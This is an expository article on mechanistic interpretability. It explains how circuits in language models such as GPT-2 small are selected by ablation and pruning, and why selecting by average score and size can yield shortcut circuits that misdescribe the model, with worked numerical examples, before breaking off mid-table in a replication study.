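# Shortcut circuits in language models: why small circuits chosen for their average score can mislead, and how to test them

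## What a circuit is, how it is selected, and where a shortcut can lie

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations a neural network performs by examining its internals. In language models, researchers usually explain these computations in terms of circuits. A circuit is a small part of the model that researchers claim carries out one task, such as closing a quotation mark or choosing the right name to end a sentence. Circuits are attractive because nobody can read a whole model, and a circuit may do the task with one or two per cent of the model's connections. But the claim can be false. Researchers usually choose a circuit because it is small and scores well on average over a set of prompts, and a circuit can meet both conditions through a shortcut, which is a rule that uses a cue correlated with the right answer in place of the information the task requires.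 *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes shortcuts as spurious rules that hold within the training data and fail outside it. In that case the network itself has learned the shortcut, but a circuit may also follow a shortcut while the full model does something else.

### The model as a graph

Circuit researchers most often study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. It takes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token position separately. Every layer adds its results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which later layers read from (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review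 of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*).

Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split the input of any part into the contributions of all the parts before it, which lets them draw the model as a graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the heads and MLPs as nodes and draws an edge wherever one node's output enters another's input, even across many layers. This gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges. The graph ends at the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, which the model converts into probabilities.

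Other researchers use smaller nodes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models in which most weights are zero. They treat single neurons and channels as nodes and count every nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge. Circuit sizes from different studies are not directly comparable, because a circuit of 30 of these nodes is very different from a circuit of 30 attention heads.

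The working definition of a circuit in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) is a sparse subgraph of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on the task. Under this definition, whether a sparse subgraph counts as a circuit depends only on its output.

### Switching off everything else

To see what a subgraph does by itself, researchers run the whole model and ablate the rest: they overwrite the activations (the numbers that a part outputs on a given prompt) of everything outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues write this as a rule for the input of each node. For every incoming edge *e* from a node *u*, the node receives

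*i*ₑ · *z*ᵤ + (1 − *i*ₑ) · *z*′ᵤ

and sums the results. Here *i*ₑ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, *z*ᵤ is what *u* outputs on the current run, and *z*′ᵤ is a replacement. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary model. With none, the prompt has no effect on the answer and only the replacements count.

Ablation methods differ in the value they substitute for an activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple but may disrupt later parts of the model that depend on its usual size as a constant. Mean ablation uses the activation's average over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value from another prompt. The argument for resampling, as Rai and colleagues relate it, is that an average can be a value the model never produces. For example, if the activations of a part lie on a circle, their mean lies at the empty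 centre. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that scores are highly sensitive to the choice of replacement.

### One selection from start to finish

The best-known example is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is to give the indirect object, which is whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. Here the subject is John, so the right answer is "Mary".

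The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. The prompts used to select a circuit are called the discovery set. They then checked that the model could do the task. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the subject's name 99.3 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues then needed replacement values. Mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps information they share. Every IOI prompt contains one name twice, so an average over IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that a name is duplicated, and a circuit could have used that fact without computing it. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

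The search ran backwards from the output. For each head, Wang and colleagues replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its value on a three-name prompt and measured how much the score changed. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. They then looked for the earlier heads that influence those few, and so on back towards the names. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) turned this search into an algorithm, ACDC. It starts with the full graph and visits the nodes from last to first. At each node it removes the incoming edges one at a time and measures how much further each removal moves the output, on average, from the original model's output. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out permanently. On another task in GPT-2 small, completing a span of years, it kept 68 of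 about 32,000 edges.

Pruning reaches the same kind of result by optimisation. Gao and colleagues attach an on-off switch to every node. They keep the model's weights fixed and train the switches to jointly minimise task loss and circuit size.

The last step is to choose which circuit to report. Gao and colleagues take the smallest one that reaches a task loss of 0.15. Hanna and colleagues try a range of sizes, from 30 edges upwards, and aim for a circuit with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges that recovers at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. Both are forms of average-case selection, because they judge circuits by their mean score over the discovery set and favour smaller ones.

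For IOI, the manual search by Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. Three classes perform the main steps. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and mark the name as repeated. S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Two further classes, previous token heads and induction heads, detect the repetition by another route. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, and backup name movers take over the copying when the researchers knock out the regular ones. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all other attention heads and left the MLPs untouched, the circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's score.

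### What the scores measure

Task loss, the crudest of the measures, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the circuit gives to the correct token, averaged over prompts. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of roughly 86 per cent. The formula does not include the full model's output, so if the model gets a tenth of the prompts wrong, a circuit that answers them correctly scores better than one that reproduces the errors, even though the first circuit describes the model less accurately.

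KL divergence avoids this problem. If *P* is the model's distribution over next tokens and *Q* is the circuit's, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens *w* of *P*(*w*) · log(*P*(*w*)/*Q*(*w*)), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A circuit with a low KL divergence gives the model's answers on these prompts, including its errors, but may arrive at them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy model whose workings were known in advance. The transcoders (tools that re-describe a model's layers in more readable units) rewrote a computation of several successive steps as a sum of one-step computations, while still matching the model's behaviour.

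For IOI the usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. Rai and colleagues recommend this measure in general because it cancels the effect of parts that promote both answers equally. But it also ignores every other word in the vocabulary. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49 per cent, and most of the rest goes to those other words. This is probably one reason why reports of the model's accuracy on IOI vary so much. Wang and colleagues obtained 99.3 per cent by comparing only the two names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report 92 per cent in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, when the model can answer with any word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent.

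A faithfulness score puts the circuit's performance in relation to the model's. In the form that Mueller and colleagues use, it is

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

where *m* is a measure such as the logit difference and "empty" is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that circuit and model score the same, and 0 means that the circuit does no better than nothing. Wang and colleagues use the plain difference between model and circuit instead, which for their circuit is 0.46 out of 3.56.

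Mueller and colleagues fairly criticise the field for using "faithfulness" to describe two different aims. Some researchers want to find only the parts of a model that help performance, while others want every part that affects it, including those that hurt it. A circuit that omits the negative name movers may score above 1, which looks good for the first aim but is an error for the second. They therefore split the score into two measures, one that rewards high *f* across many circuit sizes and one that penalises any distance from 1.

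Even with the split, a circuit that is much more confident than the model on half the prompts and much less confident on the other half can score exactly 1, because both sides of the comparison are averages. Calling a circuit faithful is also a much stronger claim than reporting a high faithfulness score. It means that the circuit gives the model's answers by the computation the model uses, including on prompts outside the discovery set, which a ratio of averages on the discovery set cannot establish.

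Wang and colleagues considered one score insufficient, so they added two criteria, completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if its score stays close to the model's after any subset *K* of the circuit is removed from both. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so in practice only a sample can be tested. For the 26-head circuit, removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. But a greedy search for bad subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test. A circuit is minimal if, for every node, there is some set of other nodes whose removal leaves that node making a clear difference to the score. All 26 heads passed, though some had an effect of only about 1 per cent.

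Minimality does not protect against shortcuts, since every node in a circuit may be necessary to the shortcut. Completeness is a better test but still leaves a gap. Gao and colleagues, like several others, use a related test that takes less compute, in which they delete the circuit from the model and check that performance collapses. A collapse shows that the model needs these nodes, but the circuit may still pass the test while using them for a different purpose than the full model does, once everything around them is frozen.

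### Where the shortcut lies

The statement "a shortcut was found" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the model, the circuit, or both use the shortcut. Each can rely on either the shortcut or the required computation, which gives four combinations.

| | Circuit uses the required computation | Circuit uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the required computation** | Faithful | Shortcut circuit |
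| **Model uses the shortcut** | Unfaithful, and flatters the model | Faithful, and exposes the model's flaw |

The IOI circuit partly belongs in the bottom right cell, which is easy to misread as a failure of the method. The circuit's rule is to suppress the name that occurs twice. In the discovery set that name is always the subject, but in other text it need not be. Wang and colleagues tested whether the model relies on duplication by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names occur twice. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of cases in which it preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, that share was 0.4 per cent, so the additional text by itself did not cause the errors. The model does rely on duplication, and a circuit with this rule describes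 it correctly in that respect. The reliance is only partial, however, since GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name about three times in four when both names were repeated. Wang and colleagues do not claim to understand fully what happens on these prompts.

In a second case from Gao and colleagues, a circuit determines whether the model closes a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole context. The average gets diluted as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would fail on long lists. The unpruned model did fail on them.

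The top right cell is the dangerous one because the circuit is small, readable and high-scoring, yet describes something the model does not do. The circuit's rule and the model's computation agree on the discovery set because no prompt there separates the cue from the required information. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post that replicates the work of Gao and colleagues, pruning on a pronoun version of IOI often returned a circuit that used the wrong name as its cue, although the model's own answers rule out that it does this. Someone who trusted such a circuit would report a defect that the model lacks and would mispredict the model's behaviour on new prompts.

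The bottom left cell shows the opposite error, in which the circuit does the task properly but the model uses a shortcut. Selection by task loss can also produce this error, because correct answers lower the loss whether or not the model would have given them.

A circuit can also be incomplete, which is a different fault. Suppose, as Wang and colleagues do, that a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that includes only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score. It is accurate as far as it goes, and it will keep matching the model's answers on new prompts because the missing sub-circuit computes the same thing. But it would wrongly lead us to expect that deleting the included sub-circuit breaks the model. The backup name movers are a real example of such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover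 heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

Selecting for small size makes such omissions almost inevitable. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls such an arrangement an OR gate. The paper proves that, for circuits that decompose into simple logic gates, the smallest set of edges with the best faithfulness keeps exactly one edge from each OR gate. It also reports that in the IOI circuit, the edges entering an OR gate almost always come from heads with the same function, so the omitted edges usually duplicate the one that is kept. Wang and colleagues saw the effect in a naive version of their circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. The naive circuit's score differed from the model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but random knockouts showed that it was incomplete.

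One circuit can have both faults. In an OR gate with unlike inputs, one branch might perform the required computation and the other follow the shortcut, with either sufficient on every prompt in the discovery set. The smallest circuit may then keep only the shortcut branch. Strictly, this circuit is incomplete, since the model uses both branches, but it will fail as a shortcut circuit does when the cue does not match the answer. A large completeness gap would show that something is missing, but omitting a harmless copy would produce the same gap. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the gap alone whether the missing branch is a copy or the required computation.

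## Why a good average score and a small size can favour a shortcut

Even a search that works perfectly can select a shortcut circuit when a faithful circuit is among the candidates. Whether it does depends on what fraction of the prompts in the discovery set expose the shortcut, how badly the shortcut circuit does on those prompts, and how many fewer nodes it has than the faithful circuit.

### The selection objective

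Pruning methods usually minimise a sum of this form:

*J*(*C*) = mean loss of *C* over the discovery set + λ · |*C*|

Here |*C*| is the number of nodes in the circuit *C*, and λ (lambda) is the amount each node adds to the sum, in units of loss. Gao and colleagues train their on-off switches on such a sum, using task loss. Their λ starts at 0.0001, and an automatic tuner adjusts it for each model and task. They use a slightly different rule to make their final choice, picking the smallest circuit with a mean loss of at most 0.15. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, similarly describes circuit discovery in general as a search for a minimal subgraph that keeps performance within a chosen margin when everything else is ablated.

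A rule that picks the circuit with the lowest sum of average error and size penalty can favour a shortcut. The average counts every prompt equally, so a large error on a few prompts can add no more to the sum than a small error on many. The penalty is the same for every node, whatever the node does. Suppose that the cue gives the right answer on nearly every prompt in the discovery set, and that some small set of nodes can answer from the cue once everything else is ablated. Suppose also that the required computation takes more steps than reading the cue, so that a faithful circuit needs more nodes. The extra nodes then improve the score only on the few prompts where the cue fails. If that improvement, averaged over the whole set, is smaller than the penalty for the extra nodes, the shortcut circuit has the lower total.

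### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose we want a circuit for the IOI task, and nearly all prompts in the discovery set name the recipient first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The few remaining prompts name the recipient second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer to both example prompts is "Mary".

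A faithful circuit with 12 nodes finds the repeated name and suppresses it. Its loss is 0.05 on every prompt, so it gives the right name a probability of about 95 per cent. A shortcut circuit with 5 nodes copies whichever name comes first. Its loss is also 0.05 on the common prompts, but 3.0 on the rare ones, where it gives the right name a probability of 5 per cent.

If *p* is the share of rare prompts, the shortcut circuit has a mean loss of 0.05 + 2.95*p*. With λ = 0.01, its 5 nodes add 0.05, for a total of 0.10 + 2.95*p*. The faithful circuit's total is 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17, so the shortcut circuit has the lower total when *p* is below 0.07/2.95, or about 2.4 per cent. The rule "smallest circuit with a mean loss of at most 0.15" selects the shortcut circuit whenever it meets that target, which it does for *p* up to about 3.4 per cent.

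| Share of rare prompts | Shortcut circuit: mean loss | Shortcut circuit: total | Faithful circuit: total | Winner with λ = 0.01 | Winner with target loss 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.170 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| 1% | 0.080 | 0.130 | 0.170 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| 2% | 0.109 | 0.159 | 0.170 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| 3% | 0.139 | 0.189 | 0.170 | Faithful | Shortcut |
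| 4% | 0.168 | 0.218 | 0.170 | Faithful | Faithful |

At 2 per cent, the winning circuit is confidently wrong on one prompt in fifty. In general, under the penalised sum, the shortcut circuit wins when

*p* · Δ < λ · *s*

where Δ is the extra loss on a rare prompt and *s* is the number of nodes saved.

Lowering λ narrows the range of rare-prompt frequencies at which the shortcut circuit wins. At 0.0001, where Gao and colleagues start their tuning, the shortcut circuit in the example would win only if fewer than one prompt in about 4,200 were rare. The target-loss rule does not use λ. Under that rule, the limit depends on the gap of 0.10 between the faithful circuit's loss and the target, because errors on rare prompts can raise the shortcut circuit's average loss by that much before it misses the target. Tightening the target from 0.15 to 0.06 would lower the limit on the share of rare prompts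 from 3.4 to 0.34 per cent.

Neither change helps if the discovery set contains no rare prompts. If the two circuits give the same outputs on every prompt in the set, every average of those outputs is also the same. The choice then depends only on size, so any positive λ selects the shortcut circuit. Adding thousands more prompts with the recipient first would not change this.

Rare prompts can also be missing by chance. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, report that averaging over 10 to 100 examples is typically enough for stable results. But if 2 per cent of all prompts are rare, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 13 per cent chance of containing none, and a sample of 10 has an 82 per cent chance. Even if the true share is 5 per cent, about a quarter of samples of 100 contain three rare prompts or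 fewer, which is too few to reject the shortcut circuit under the target-loss rule. A stable average doesn't show that the sample includes enough rare prompts, because leaving them out would make the average more stable.

### Scoring the worst group

One remedy is to divide the prompts into groups, compute the mean loss in each, and judge the circuit by its worst group. In the example, where the groups are the two name orders, the faithful circuit has a mean loss of 0.05 in both groups, and the shortcut circuit has a mean loss of 3.0 in its worst group. With the size penalty added, the totals are 0.17 and 3.05. These totals don't depend on the share of rare prompts, provided there are some.

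Worst-group scoring makes no difference if the set contains no rare prompts. It also fails if the researcher divides the prompts in the wrong way. Suppose rare prompts make up 2 per cent of the set, and we group by template instead of name order, with the rare prompts spread evenly over the templates. Every group then has a mean loss of 0.109, because the common prompts dilute the rare prompts' high loss within each group, just as they did across the whole set. Even the worst group therefore meets the target of 0.15.

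Sun defines such divisions formally. A task is a distribution over inputs and answers, a partition splits it into cells, and a subtask is the task restricted to one cell. A task can be partitioned in many ways. For example, Sun mentions splitting addition problems by whether they require carrying a digit or by how many digits the numbers have. The definition doesn't specify which partition will isolate the prompts where a shortcut fails, so a researcher needs some idea of what the cue might be to find it.

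Sun's experiments with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2b show why pooling groups is risky. He divided addition problems into 64 subtasks by the length of each number, from one to eight digits. For each subtask, he ranked the model's edges by how much ablating each one alone changed performance, then compared the rankings between subtasks. At a rank correlation of 0.6, the subtasks fell into roughly five clusters. Problems with the longer number first fell into different clusters from those with the longer number second, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A circuit selected by its mean score over all addition problems would blend these groups, and the largest group would influence it most.

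Sun uses these comparisons to predict how well a model generalises, not to select circuits. His overall measure of stability weights subtasks by their probability. He treats the skills behind improbable subtasks as unimportant, so he does not have to decide in advance which skills matter. This weighting is reasonable for predicting generalisation but wrong for detecting shortcuts, because an improbable subtask may be the only one on which a shortcut circuit and a faithful circuit differ.

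Worst-group scoring also has drawbacks. A group of two prompts gives a noisy estimate, and one mislabelled prompt in it could cause a faithful circuit to be rejected. If the model does badly on the worst group, a faithful circuit should too, so a worst-group score based on task loss would count against it. Using KL divergence within each group avoids this second problem.

### Errors that cancel across prompts

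Dilution makes a large error small, and some averages can remove it entirely. This can happen with the faithfulness score because Hsu and colleagues, like Mueller and colleagues, compute it from the circuit's mean score and the model's mean score over all prompts.

Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on every prompt, while the circuit's is 6 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. Both means are 3, so the faithfulness score is 1, yet the circuit is off by 3 on every prompt. On half of them, it gives the two names equal probability, while the model's odds are about 95 to 5 in favour of the right one.

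The mean can hide a circuit's wrong answers in the same way. Suppose 10 per cent of prompts are rare and the circuit's logit difference on them is −3, so that it prefers the wrong name as strongly as the model prefers the right one. A logit difference of about 3.67 on the other 90 per cent brings the mean back to 3, and the ratio alone would then show perfect agreement.

A circuit can easily overshoot in this way if it leaves out heads that push against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Its surplus on common prompts can then offset failures on rare ones in the average, so a score slightly above 1 may matter more than it appears to.

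Errors no longer cancel if we compare the circuit with the model on each prompt before averaging. In the example with 6 and 0, the mean absolute difference is 3 instead of zero. The mean KL divergence, counting only the two names, is about 0.30. KL divergence is never negative, so an error on one prompt cannot offset an error on another. Task loss also reveals the mismatch, because high confidence on a prompt can lower the loss only to zero, while the loss is 0.69 on each prompt where the circuit gives the two names equal probability. But all these measures are means, so they can dilute an error that occurs on only a few prompts.

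### Scoring against the correct answer

Selecting circuits by task loss can favour a shortcut over an exact copy of the model, regardless of size. Suppose the full model gives the right name a probability of 80 per cent on every prompt. A circuit that reproduces the model exactly has a task loss of 0.22, which is above the target of 0.15, so it is rejected. A shortcut that copies the first name with 95 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.05 on common prompts, so it is accepted.

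KL divergence reverses the order. The perfect copy scores 0 and the overconfident shortcut circuit scores about 0.14, again counting only the two names. With 12 and 5 nodes as before and λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.12 and 0.19, so the faithful circuit has the lower total even if the set contains no rare prompts. This works only because the shortcut circuit is more confident than the model. If its confidence also matched the model's, KL divergence would be zero for both circuits, and the smaller one would again have the lower total.

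More generally, scoring a circuit on correct answers rewards it for using any cue that predicts them, including cues the model ignores. Scoring it on how closely it matches the model's outputs at least removes the incentive to do better than the model. Hsu and colleagues likewise write that an ideal circuit should replicate the full model's behaviour rather than achieve the best task score. But their algorithm mixes the two aims, because it removes a node whenever the circuit scores higher without it and stops when the circuit's score is close enough to the model's.

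Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the final logits before they report the loss, because their pruned models often have badly calibrated confidence. They say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. With such a correction, a circuit that only weakly favours the right answer can still reach a low loss.

### Searching through many subsets

A model that does not use the cue may still contain a circuit that does, partly because pruning searches an enormous number of subsets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of them. Each choice, with the rest ablated, is a slightly different network, and pruning keeps one that scores well. Ablated parts can also cancel each other's effects in ways that happen to help.

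A search of this kind can raise accuracy well above chance even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) took image classifiers with random, untrained weights. Such a network gets about 10 per cent of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset right, which is chance level for ten digits. They set some of the weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. They chose their first masks, which specify the weights to keep, by training a copy of the network and selecting the weights that had become large without changing sign. With these masks, the untrained network reached 80 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 24 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

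Zhou and colleagues then optimised the masks directly, by training a probability of keeping each weight. Accuracy rose to 95.3 per cent on MNIST and 65.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. When they also rescaled the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, the best masks reached 97.8 per cent on MNIST, against 97.7 for ordinary training, and 76.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 78.3. They concluded that masking is itself a form of training. These figures are for test images the search had not used, so the masks had captured something general about digits and photographs. But the masks could also overfit the training images, and on two of the networks this was bad enough that the researchers stopped the optimisation early.

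Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the result to ImageNet, a much harder image benchmark. They gave each weight a score, kept the top-scoring 30 per cent in each layer, and trained only the scores. They obtained a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights with 73.3 per cent accuracy from a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50. A smaller standard network, ResNet-34, reaches the same accuracy with 21.8 million trained weights. The random weights in each layer had the same magnitude and differed only in sign; with normally distributed weights, the accuracy was 67.95 per cent.

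Their explanation is a counting argument. Let *q* be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork is good enough, and let *S* be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none is good enough is then roughly (1 − *q*)^*S*, which approaches zero as *S* grows. The formula is best read as an intuition, because it treats subnetworks as independent and they are not. But one of their experiments supports it directly. When they made the full network wider and kept the subnetwork's size fixed, there were more subnetworks to choose from, and accuracy went up.

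The effect also appears in language tasks. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) created the layers of a translation model by applying different masks to one random layer. The model scored 29.45 and 17.29 on two benchmarks in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. With a pretrained embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, it scored 34.14 and 25.24, or 98 and 92 per cent of trained models' scores.

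In all these experiments the original network could not do the task, so the masked network's ability came from the search. Good performance after pruning therefore does not prove that the unpruned model performs the same computation. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* cites this work as a reason to distrust pruned circuits, and its author went on to show that pruning a trained language model can even produce a circuit for a nonsense task.

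A reader of that post objected that a large enough heap of random metal scraps will contain one that works as a screw, yet the shape of a real screw is still good evidence of what it is for. The reader is right that accidental circuits in random networks do not show that circuits in trained models are accidental. But their existence does mean that a high score is weaker evidence when the search had more freedom to choose.

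Those masks also differ greatly from circuits. Ramanujan and colleagues kept millions of individual weights, while a circuit may consist of a few dozen nodes. Their networks were most accurate with 30 to 70 per cent of the weights and did poorly with very few. On this evidence alone, we should not expect a search through a random network to find a good circuit with 1 per cent of its parts. But a trained language model already has nodes that respond to names, positions and genders, because they are useful for other tasks. A search for a shortcut circuit therefore only has to connect the right nodes to the output by removing whatever normally interferes.

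Researchers widen the search further when they use the same criterion to choose between methods. The replication's author switched from mean to zero ablation early on because zero ablation gave smaller circuits at the same loss. In hindsight, the author thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

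### When the argument fails

A shortcut need not be smaller than the real computation. If the shortcut circuit in the worked example had 15 nodes instead of 5, the size penalty would favour the faithful circuit, which would win even with no rare prompts in the set. This can happen when the model has a compact mechanism for the task and would need many nodes to imitate it from a cue. The circuit for the nonsense task, for example, needed about 30 nodes, while the circuit for the ordinary task needed about 10. Size also depends on what the researcher counts. Wang and colleagues counted only attention heads and left all MLPs intact, so any step that an MLP performed added nothing to the circuit's size.

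A size penalty also helps by reducing the number of circuits that could fit the data by luck. There are about 480 million ways to choose 5 of 144 heads, and about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26. Suppose, unrealistically, that every subset guessed at random on 50 two-choice prompts. Each would have about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of getting all 50 right. We would still expect about 10¹³ perfect scores among the 26-head subsets, but there would almost certainly be none among the 5-head subsets. A good score is therefore less likely to be a fluke for a small circuit than for a large one.

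A shortcut circuit, however, relies on a cue that predicts the answer in the discovery set and will predict it equally well on new prompts from the same templates. Testing on such prompts therefore exposes circuits that fit by luck, but not shortcut circuits. In the mask experiments, the fit was due to luck, and new images of the same kind were enough to reveal the overfitting.

The size penalty helps remove noise. Some nodes affect the loss slightly but add nothing to the explanation, and Gao and colleagues had to delete a few of these by hand because pruning had left them in. Under the penalised sum, a node is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the mean loss by more than λ, the penalty per node. With λ = 0.01, this excludes a node that lowers the loss by 0.009 on every prompt. It also excludes a node whose removal would raise the loss by 3.0 on 0.3 per cent of prompts, because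 the mean effect is also 0.009. The first node may well be noise, but the second may be what separates the required computation from the shortcut. Telling them apart requires looking at their effects on individual prompts, since their mean effects are the same.

Finally, the argument concerns the best circuit under the selection rule, which a real search may not find. Sun notes that exact circuit search is computationally intractable, so every practical method approximates it. A weak search may miss the shortcut circuit and return a faithful one, and repeated runs may return different circuits. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits at every target loss with learned masks than by picking the nodes with the highest estimated importance. But a better search is also more likely to find a shortcut circuit if that circuit has the lowest total.

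The argument therefore holds under four conditions: the cue matches the answer on all but a small share of the discovery set, some nodes can produce the answer from the cue once the rest are ablated, the resulting circuit is smaller than the faithful one, and the search can find it. Under the penalised sum, the reduction in the size penalty must also exceed the added loss from rare prompts. Under a target loss, any reduction in size is enough as long as the circuit meets the target. Before pruning, a researcher can check the first condition by counting the prompts on which a suspected cue and the answer disagree, but only for cues she has thought of.

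## Pruning experiments in which the circuit uses a shortcut and the model does not

In a small language model trained on simple stories, pruning often produced circuits that used the wrong name to choose between "him" and "her", although the full model mostly used the right one. The pruning method came from Gao and colleagues, who had used it to find small, readable circuits and had checked that their models depend on those circuits.

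### Weight-sparse training and mask learning

In an ordinary, dense model, almost every weight is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to every channel of the residual stream, and a single concept may spread over many neurons. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Most of the models have eight layers, and all were trained on Python code. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, so the team does not expect this kind of training to produce leading systems.

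The team wrote 20 tasks to measure how interpretable a model is, each offering two possible continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model must choose a single or double quotation mark to close a string, and the two versions of a prompt differ only in the mark that opened the string.

Gao and colleagues control each node's on-off switch with a learned number between −1 and 1, and the node stays in the circuit if the number is positive. They mean-ablate all other nodes, using averages over the pretraining data. A small change in the number usually doesn't flip the switch, so ordinary gradient descent can't train it. They therefore compute the gradients as if the switch were a smooth function. After training the masks, they look for the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches the target loss of 0.15. They tune the settings automatically, trying 256 combinations for each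 model and task.

With this method, circuits in sparse models had roughly 16 times fewer edges, averaged over the tasks, than circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another registers which kind it is. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

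The team confirmed that the task loss stays low when they mean-ablate everything outside a circuit, though pruning had selected the circuits for that property. The circuits also passed the deletion check, since performance collapsed without them. The team then traced the computation in three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and tested their descriptions by changing the activations of individual nodes.

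Gao and colleagues also defend their choice of mean ablation. Freezing hundreds of nodes at their averages can put the rest of the model into states it never reaches on real text. They argue that this should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. This is plausible for an ablation picked at random, but pruning searches for the ablations with the lowest loss, so it will tend to find the unusual ones that help. They concede that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

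### The replication

Jacob Drori repeated the work on other models and tasks in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a LessWrong forum post written as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. The models have two layers and were trained on 2 billion tokens from the SimpleStories dataset. One is dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three are sparse, with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, and the share of weights that are nonzero ranges from one in 64 to one in 500.

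Drori pruned them on three tasks. In the pronoun task, the model continues a phrase like "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The pronoun version of IOI adds a second person, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first person named. In the third task, the model predicts whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the question task, only two did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. Drori then checked whether the circuits describe what the models do.

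### Two rules that fit the same prompts

For the pronoun version of IOI, Drori pruned only on prompts whose two names differ in gender. On those prompts, the rules "match the first name's gender" and "take the opposite of the second name's gender" always give the same pronoun. The rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender.

| First name | Second name | Right answer | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name | In the discovery set |
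|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him | Yes |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her | Yes |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her | No |
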